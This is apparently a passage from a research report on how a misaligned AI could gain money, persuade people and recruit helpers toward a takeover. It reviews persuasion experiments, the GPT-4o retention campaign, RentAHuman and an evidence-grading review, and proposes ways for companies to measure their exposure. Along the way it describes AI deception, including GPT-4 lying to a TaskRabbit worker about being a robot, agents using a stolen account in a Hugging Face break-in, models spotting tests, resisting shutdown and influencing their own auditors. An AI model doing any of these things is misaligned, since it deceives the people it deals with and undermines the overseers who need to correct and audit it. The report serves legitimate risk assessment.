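Most of these systems control how much an agent can spend for a shopper. They apply less to agents that receive money, as the ones running businesses did. The main safeguard for those agents is an owner who reads the accounts.

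### From income to power

Karnofsky expected AI systems to earn money and spend it on computers that would run more copies. Whether that works depends on what a copy earns and what it costs to run. Let *w* be the amount one copy earns in a month after its other expenses, and *c* the cost of running it for a month. If the copies spend all their income on renting computers, a population that starts with N₀ copies will have grown after *t* months to:

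N(*t*) = N₀ × (*w*/*c*)^*t*

If each copy earns 10% more than it costs, 100 copies take about eight years to become a million. If each earns twice what it costs, they take about 13 months. If each earns less than it costs, the number of copies falls to zero.

The freelance projects, which paid about $600 each, give a rough idea of the present ratio. An agent that attempted all of them and was paid only for the 15.8% it did well enough would earn about $95 per attempt. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that model's price as $40 per million output tokens, so $95 would buy about 2.4 million tokens. The projects took people about three working days on average, and by Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, matching that much human work takes between 2.4 and 24 million tokens. The agent would break even at best and spend ten times its earnings at worst.

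These figures come from different models, and an AI running on rented chips would not pay a developer's list price. But the figures suggest the ratio was below one, or not far above it, in late 2026. It could change quickly, because success rates are rising and the cost of a given level of ability has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

Growth would also slow as the copies multiplied, because they would compete for customers with one another and with everyone else's AI. Demand for same-day funeral programmes, for example, could not support a hundred copies.

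A small income would be enough to keep a small model running. One of the smaller Qwen models can run on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit of $15,000 is within that range. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need about 63 of these chips, which would cost $550,000 to $1.1 million a year. The $826 that the 15 real businesses took in would rent those 63 chips for 7 to 13 hours.

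Large companies operate on a far greater scale. At the same prices, renting as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost between $15 billion and $30 billion a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that corporate investment in AI worldwide more than doubled in 2025.

Even billions of dollars don't give their owner control of a country. Many companies spend that much every year and still have to obey courts and tax offices. An AI would have to use the money to gain something more, such as weapons or political influence, which would require people willing to sell to it or work for it. Such large purchases attract attention, and a government can seize the money.

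If AI companies let AI systems decide how to spend their revenue, a misaligned system could direct far more money than it could earn by itself. That revenue has grown at historically fast rates, according to Stanford HAI, and the money would already have a legal owner to sign for it. A company can measure this exposure by adding up what its agents can spend without a person's approval. The figure was zero for Claudius and $1,000 for each business in the December test.

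## Experiments on persuasion by AI-written text

An AI that can't steal or earn what it needs might still persuade people to give it money, computers or permission. The question of how much text alone can achieve goes back at least to 2002, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played an AI confined to a private chat channel and tried to talk another person into letting it out. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Better evidence now comes from experiments in which AI models talked with tens of thousands of people. Like the tests of self-replication and theft, these experiments mostly measure capability.

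### The largest study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The study covered 707 positions on political issues such as healthcare, immigration and housing.

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model by text, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end:

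effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Participants received a fixed fee and could stop after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

The average effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

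Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of the AI contributed.

| What the researchers changed | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
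| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row is a projection for models larger than any at the time. Among commercial models, size alone predicted little about persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. They attribute the difference to changes in the training OpenAI did after the model's initial training.

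With extra training, a model small enough to run on a laptop also became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. An AI would therefore not need the largest models, or the data centres that run them, to be that persuasive.

The researchers also tested whether personal information made the models more persuasive. They gave the models each participant's opening rating and reasons, and in later tests added age, politics and other details. No method of personalization increased the persuasive effect by more than one point.

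Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the versions that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when researchers told it to rely on facts and 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They made about 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

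False claims don't seem to explain why these versions were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. It is more likely that these versions made more mistakes because they produced so many claims so quickly. Another AI model did the fact-checking, but Hackenburg and colleagues also had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the messages, and their ratings mostly agreed with the AI's, with a correlation of 0.84.

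### What an effect of ten points means

An effect of ten points is an average shift on a scale, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed their mind. The effect is ten points if 100 people all move from 40 to 50, and also if 20 of them move by 50 points and the other 80 don't move. We can't tell from the average how many people changed sides, because someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees.

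Some studies instead count the people who support a policy. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) recorded whether each participant expressed any support for a policy. In one test, models argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that American states charge their residents. Support was about 20 percentage points higher among people who had talked with a model than among those who had watched an unrelated video. Here, the figure means a net gain of about 20 supporters in every 100 people.

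In the same test, a campaign video raised support by about 14 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that models now outperform standard campaign advertisements. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation had seven exchanges and about 600 words from the AI. A campaign that could hold people's attention for only a minute might still do better with the video.

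Other studies report odds, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paired 820 people in the United States with either another person or GPT-4 for a short debate. In some debates, one side also received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the people debating it had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another person.

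Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30 people in 100 reach a certain level of agreement after debating a person. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.7% gives about 0.78, which corresponds to 44 people in 100. That increase of 14 people in 100 is substantial, but much smaller than an increase of 82.

Salvi and colleagues found a much smaller advantage of 21.3% when GPT-4 had no personal information, and this could be due to chance. They concluded that models can exploit personal details effectively, which seems to conflict with the 0.4 points in the Science study. The Science study deserves more weight because it was larger. Salvi's team had at most 150 debates in each group, and the plausible range for their 81.7% figure runs from 26% to 161%. The models in the Science study often had more information about each person,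 so a lack of information can't explain the difference.

### Contests between AI and human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. It found almost no difference in persuasiveness, with a combined effect (Hedges' *g*) of 0.02 in favour of AI. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation on a 100-point scale were 25 points, an effect of 0.02 would be half a point.

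The results behind that average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, such as which model they used and whether it held a conversation. Their search ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons they found, seven tested single messages and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average is a poor guide to conversations with current models. It is consistent, though, with the February 2026 summary by Bengio and colleagues that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments.

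Newer experiments found that AI was clearly more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

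| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these people might have changed their answers without any persuasion, but that should affect the AI and human groups about equally.

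Most of the models' lead came from writing faster and at greater length. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An organisation that had to let an untrusted AI talk to its staff could impose a similar limit. The AI could still do harm, since a very good human persuader can move opinion by nearly ten points.

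The contests took place entirely in text between strangers, which suits language models and probably handicaps canvassers, who usually work in person. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might friends or doctors writing to people who already trust them.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

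### Donations, petitions and other choices

Changing an opinion is usually easier than getting someone to act on it, so several 2026 studies measured what people did. In the last of the contests with human persuaders, 18 canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a canvasser. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

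Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions by entering their name and email address on a separate website. In two studies with 14,779 people, talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that studies of opinion may therefore be a poor guide to how AI affects behaviour. Their evidence for this is only suggestive, because the first study compared just 15 versions. It found a correlation of 0.05 between opinion change and signatures, but the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. A stronger reason to separate opinion from action is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't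 already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did.

Persuasion can greatly change choices that matter little to people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose a book. One in five of the books had a sponsor, so random choice would have led 20% of people to a sponsored book. The share who chose one ranged from 22% to 61%, depending on the version of the experiment. Most people have little reason to resist a suggestion about what to read, so the highest figure is weak evidence of how easily they could be persuaded on decisions they care about.

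Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied manipulation specifically, which it defines as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative techniques. They gave another version a hidden goal but no such instructions, and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, which is a harder test for the model than a comparison with people who saw no arguments.

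The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. In the health tests, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health may have made it less engaging.

For each subject, the researchers measured two changes in belief and two actions. The groups differed on all six measures of belief but on only two of the six actions: signing a petition about a policy and staking a small bonus on an investment. People who talked with the model were no more willing to donate to a political group or pay for a supplement than people who read the cards.

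The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. The second figure is some evidence about the model's propensity to manipulate, though a person had still given it the hidden goal. Using the techniques more often usually made no difference to the outcome, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief. Counting manipulative replies therefore doesn't measure how much a model influences people, so a company would need to measure both.

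### From persuasion to takeover

The experiments provide some of the evidence on recruitment that Karnofsky's argument lacked. They show that AI can change opinions and prompt small actions, sometimes better than experts can. For a takeover, an AI would need people to do much more, such as giving it access they had promised to protect or refusing an order to shut it down. People could lose their jobs or be prosecuted for these acts. Nobody in the experiments risked more than a few pounds, and researchers can't ethically subject people to serious harm.

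Participants were also paid volunteers. In the contests with human persuaders, half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes, and people rarely spend that long on an unsolicited message. This objection is weaker for a chatbot that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, some of them about politics, so a misaligned model running such a chatbot would already have their attention.

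In nearly all of these conversations, participants heard only one side. Outside a laboratory, someone considering a risky request can ask a colleague, search for information or consult another AI, and an employer can warn its staff in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect, so a warning would probably have to address the argument itself. If both sides had equally persuasive AI, much of the advantage AI showed over human opponents might disappear.

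The fading of persuasion is a bigger problem for an AI that needs help for months than for one that needs a single action. A person who reveals a password during a conversation has already done the damage, even if they regret it the next day. But to keep a secret or maintain a server for months, they would need repeated persuasion or some other reason to continue, such as pay or emotional attachment.

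The best argument that persuasion could still be enough is that an AI could hold a very large number of conversations and would need only a few to succeed. In a typical AI conversation in the contests, the model wrote about 1,900 words, or roughly 2,500 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that costs about 10 cents, so 100,000 such conversations would cost about $10,000, not counting the smaller cost of processing people's replies.

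But each conversation is also a chance for someone to report the AI. Let *h* be the chance that a conversation produces a person willing to do something serious for the AI, and *r* the chance that the person reports it instead. After *n* conversations, the AI can expect:

helpers = *nh*  and  reports = *nr*

Suppose one person in 10,000 would help and one in 1,000 would report the attempt. A hundred thousand conversations would then produce about ten helpers and 100 reports. If the reports are independent, the chance of no report in the first 10,000 conversations is (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. These rates are invented, because no experiment has measured either one, but the example shows that having more conversations helps an AI only if people seldom report it or nobody acts on the reports. People could realistically fail to act on reports, since OpenAI's staff saw several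 warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the tests continue.

A more selective AI would be reported less often but would lose the advantage of approaching many people. It would have to succeed with particular people, such as a system administrator or a government official, and averages from the general public are a poor guide to how they would respond. An average effect of ten points doesn't show whether a few people would do almost anything for the AI. Personal information made AI only very slightly more persuasive in the Science study, which is weak evidence that people don't differ enormously in which arguments move them. Knowing more about an issue may also help people resist persuasion, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

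Changing people's opinions could be dangerous in itself if those people decide whether an AI is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could influence its own auditors. An auditor who wrongly approved a system would be doing their normal job and would not knowingly be acting against their own interests. The experiments are more relevant to this case than to recruiting accomplices, because participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

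Unlike the participants, auditors can test a system directly, read its logs and take longer than 14 minutes, and they don't have to let it argue its own case. But they may rely on AI to do much of the reading, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did.

In a more relevant experiment, researchers would pay people to follow a rule, have one model try to persuade them to break it, and let another person or model argue for following it. They would measure how many people broke the rule and how many reported the attempt, instead of the average change in opinion. They could include professional auditors and administrators as well as online volunteers, and use harmless rules and small sums of money.

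## The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose what the models asked people to do. Since August 2025, thousands of people have campaigned on their own initiative to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o running. Nothing published shows that the model sought this, so the campaign is evidence about whether an AI could get human help, but not about what any AI intends.

### Withdrawal, return and retirement

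OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for 451 days it was ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and customers lost GPT-4o as soon as they received the new model (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). GPT-4o remained available only through the API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

Users complained at once. In a question session on Reddit with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that others said they had cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying customers could choose it. He said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if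 it ever removed the model again.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February.

In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that the 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage counts all ChatGPT users, but only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so it understates how popular the model was among people who could use it.

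Versions of the model stayed available longer in the API. The oldest version was due to end on 23 October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API altogether.

### What the campaigners said and did

The campaigners used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person called it a partner in their creative business. Another had named it Rui and felt that no other model could be him.

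Such attachment doesn't surprise psychologists. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people evolved to form bonds, and that they also develop strong feelings about cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, said that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing support they had relied on.

Many campaigners wanted more than the model's return. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% called for continued access to GPT-4o. About 13% objected to how others portrayed the model's users, for instance as addicted or delusional. These percentages are approximate because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini and has not yet checked how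 accurately it classified the demands.

More than 21,000 people had signed a petition by 17 February (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Campaigners sent thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman and complained to OpenAI's investors. Some used the API to build their own versions of the model. In October 2026, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it retires, but not the training data or methods.

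### Did the campaign change the outcome?

The protests of August 2025 changed OpenAI's decision, as the company acknowledges. Paying customers kept GPT-4o for about six more months as a result, and OpenAI says the feedback also shaped the personality of its next models. The second campaign did not prevent the retirement, although Wu found that posting peaked around that time.

Commercial pressure probably explains much of the difference. In August, subscribers were leaving because they had lost a model that had been the default until that week. By February, few people chose it, and OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned it.

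OpenAI also restored GPT-4o despite knowing that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It had admitted this a few days before the GPT-5 launch, in a statement that Willison quotes. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

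Customers' attachment therefore helped to keep a model in use after its developer had reasons to replace it. A misaligned AI could benefit from the same pressure without doing anything to create it. But the weakness in GPT-4o was far from evidence of an attempt to take control, and OpenAI might have ignored the protests if it had found such evidence. Withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT took 190 days from the first decision to the final shutdown. Developers could measure this kind of pressure by recording how long each withdrawal takes, and why.

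*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern in itself, because a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without any plan by the model, since developers train models partly on what people like, and people defend things they like. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

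There is little evidence of what GPT-4o told users about its retirement, and it is anecdotal. Sixth Tone describes a woman in China who held a funeral for the model, which she regarded as her husband. She said it had asked her to think of its successor as their child. In that conversation the model encouraged her to accept the change, but one conversation can't show how it usually behaved.

People also campaign for products that they don't regard as companions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition that soon followed, mainly cites work, education and accessibility as reasons to keep them. Some of the support for GPT-4o probably also came from people with practical reasons for keeping it.

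### Signs of attachment among ChatGPT's users

The campaigners were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and many more people show signs of attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania.

| Weekly users | Signs of heightened attachment (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
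|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 1.05 million | 490,000 |
| 800 million | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 million | 700,000 |

Bengio and colleagues give the figure of 490,000. Platformer used the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025. The last row is closer to ChatGPT's present size, but it relies on the percentages not having changed since then. OpenAI has replaced its models several times in that period. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

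These estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for an uncommon disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a made-up example, 0.05% of users are really attached in this way, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.14% of users, close to OpenAI's figure, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms. A detector that missed many attached users would push the estimate down instead.

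OpenAI's attachment category covers people who seem to favour the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Even perfect figures for this category would not measure how many people would obey an AI, because someone can depend on a chatbot for comfort and still refuse to break a law for it, just as most people would refuse a friend.

The figure for psychosis and mania is even weaker evidence of obedience, because it counts people who may be ill and need care. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the figure doesn't distinguish psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, though chatbots might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Such people might be easier for an AI to mislead, but nobody has measured whether they are.

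Fewer than 2% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of attachment (the middle row) signed the GPT-4o petition, even if every signature came from that group. The comparison is rough because many of them used other models and had nothing to protest about. Signing also takes only a minute and carries almost no risk, unlike the help a takeover would need.

### Four reasons people might help an AI

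The campaign mostly shows one reason people might help an AI, which is attachment to it. They might also help because of their beliefs, because the AI pays them, or because they don't know they are working for it.

Users can stay attached to a model for months without being paid, but their attachment doesn't easily transfer to another system. The people who wanted GPT-4o back often disliked GPT-5, though both came from the same company and ran in the same app. A misaligned AI could not count on people's loyalty to an earlier model, and they might be hostile to it if it had replaced that model. It could also lose its own supporters by asking for something that seemed out of character.

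Some people might help an AI they had never spoken to because they believe that AI systems are conscious and deserve to continue, or that AI should be free of human control. In Wu's study, about 12% of the posts that made a demand concerned rights and welfare, but that category covers the rights of users as well as those of AI. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports of harm and found a belief in AI consciousness in 57 of them, compared with romantic attachment in 15. Those reports were not about the campaigners, and a collection of harmful cases can't show how common the belief or the attachment is among ordinary users. People can also believe that an AI is conscious without wanting to give it power, as many do with animals.

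An AI that has money can also pay people who feel no affection for it and don't believe in its cause. RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites a WIRED count of more than 518,000 sign-ups by the middle of the month. Semafor reports about 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

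Those figures imply about 47 registered people for every advertisement, but signing up is free, so they may overstate how many people are willing to work. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed more than 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a package attracted 30 applicants and still wasn't done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. In early 2026, organising and completing the work seems to have been harder than finding people. This may have improved since, as the company says it now uses the service in experiments such as an AI-managed laundromat.

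People on RentAHuman know that an agent may be hiring them. The best-known case of someone who didn't know is from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release. According to OpenAI's report on the model, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model carry it out, so it shows that a person could be deceived this way, but not that GPT-4 would have tried it unprompted.

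Ignorance may be the easiest of the four reasons to exploit, because the helper only has to do their usual job. People already take instructions by email from colleagues and customers they have never met. One agent in the Hugging Face break-in relied on this trust when it used a stolen account to request private data. But people who don't know whom they work for will do only what seems normal for their job. They may stop as soon as they find out, and their employer's usual checks still apply.

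A company could test whether its staff would act on requests from an unidentified agent by sending them harmless ones and recording how many they carry out, question or report. Counting emotionally attached users would miss staff who comply without any such attachment.

### Small, scattered and visible groups

The GPT-4o campaign is weak evidence that an AI could raise a large human following. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study were about one for every 128,000 weekly users of ChatGPT. They posted in 38 languages, and similar protests took place on Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The campaigners were open about what they wanted, and their posts on X received 58 million views. Publicity helps people who want to change a company's decision, but it would be a serious problem for an AI that needed its helpers to stay unnoticed.

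OpenAI also kept control of the decision because it held the weights. Campaigners could ask for GPT-4o but couldn't run it themselves, and the versions that some built through the API still depended on OpenAI. If OpenAI published the weights, it could no longer withdraw the model from everyone. Developers of downloadable models such as Qwen have already given up that control. Only 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for GPT-4o to be preserved long term or made available for independent use.

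However, researchers can count a public campaign much more easily than secret help. Someone who copied a model's weights to help it would be unlikely to say so publicly. One employee with the right access could do more for an AI than 21,000 people who signed a petition. Nothing in the GPT-4o case suggests that any employee secretly helped the model, and the staff reaction that Wu records was hostile. A member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. AI companies could measure their exposure to secret help by counting the employees who can copy a model's weights or delay a shutdown without a second person's approval.

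## How researchers grade and combine the evidence

The campaign for GPT-4o, the break-in at Hugging Face and the laboratory tests are very different kinds of evidence. An overall judgement depends on how much weight each deserves and how they fit together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a systematic attempt to grade such evidence. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control.

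Some of the properties are familiar: persuasion, autonomous replication, and self-preservation, which here means resisting shutdown. Agency is the ability to plan and act independently. Goal misgeneralisation is learning the wrong goal in training, as the coin-collecting program did. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the intended task. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, including whether someone is testing it. Strategic deception is creating false beliefs to achieve something.

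### Three kinds of validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. If a model recognises a published test because the questions were in its training data, its answer shows memory rather than awareness. A test has content validity if it covers the whole property. A short debate with a stranger, for instance, covers only part of what persuasion involves. A result has external validity if it would also hold for other models or in ordinary use.

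Three of the researchers rated each study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each of the three kinds of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 sets of scores. A single "insufficient" made a result "speculative". Otherwise, a result with at least two "reasonable" scores was "highly plausible" if it supported the property and "highly implausible" if it contradicted the property. The rest were "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The researchers then gave each property an overall verdict, and estimated how it would change if the scoring were stricter or more lenient.

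| Property | Results for / against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
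| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". These labels grade the evidence for a claim, not the probability that it is true. "Weakly plausible" means that the evidence supports the claim but has significant weaknesses. A true claim can get the lowest grade if nobody has tested it well.

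No study got a "reasonable" score for external validity. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try, and no responsible researcher would do that. Real incidents can supply some of the missing evidence, but the worst ones might be impossible to detect or recover from.

The grades also do little to separate good studies from bad ones, because nearly 79% of the individual scores were "proceed with caution". Two raters gave the same score about 73% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 64% agreement because so many scores were identical. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that runs up to 1, was 0.24. Another measure, designed for lopsided scores, was 0.67. Only two of the 75 items received directly conflicting scores of "reasonable" and "insufficient".

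### Are the verdicts still current?

The models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some of the verdicts are out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models were starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. "Weakly implausible" is therefore a poor description of the models of late 2026.

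The "speculative" verdict on replication is also easy to misread. It is low only because the two studies of replication disagree, and both scored better than either study of persuasion. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems could copy themselves, while RepliBench concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat. Under the scoring rules, these findings cancel out. But if the question is whether any AI system can replicate, one sound demonstration counts for more than another model's failure.

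Palisade's replication experiment and the test of an AI-run worm came too late to be included in the review. If neither were rated "insufficient", replication would have three results for it and one against, which is enough for a rating of "weakly plausible". However, a strict rater might reject both because the researchers built the targets to be vulnerable.

The review's verdict on persuasion relies on the 820-person debate study by Salvi's team and on a 2024 experiment in which models tried to steer people towards bad decisions. It does not include the *Science* study of almost 77,000 people. Later experiments on donations and petitions covered actions as well as opinions, which improves content validity. External validity is still weak because none of them asked people to take a serious risk for an AI.

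### Money and hacking

The eight properties don't include money or hacking. Uuk and colleagues define replication as an AI's ability to create and maintain copies of itself, and divide it into getting the weights out and adapting to a new environment. An AI might have to break into a computer or pay for one to replicate, but the definition doesn't include either.

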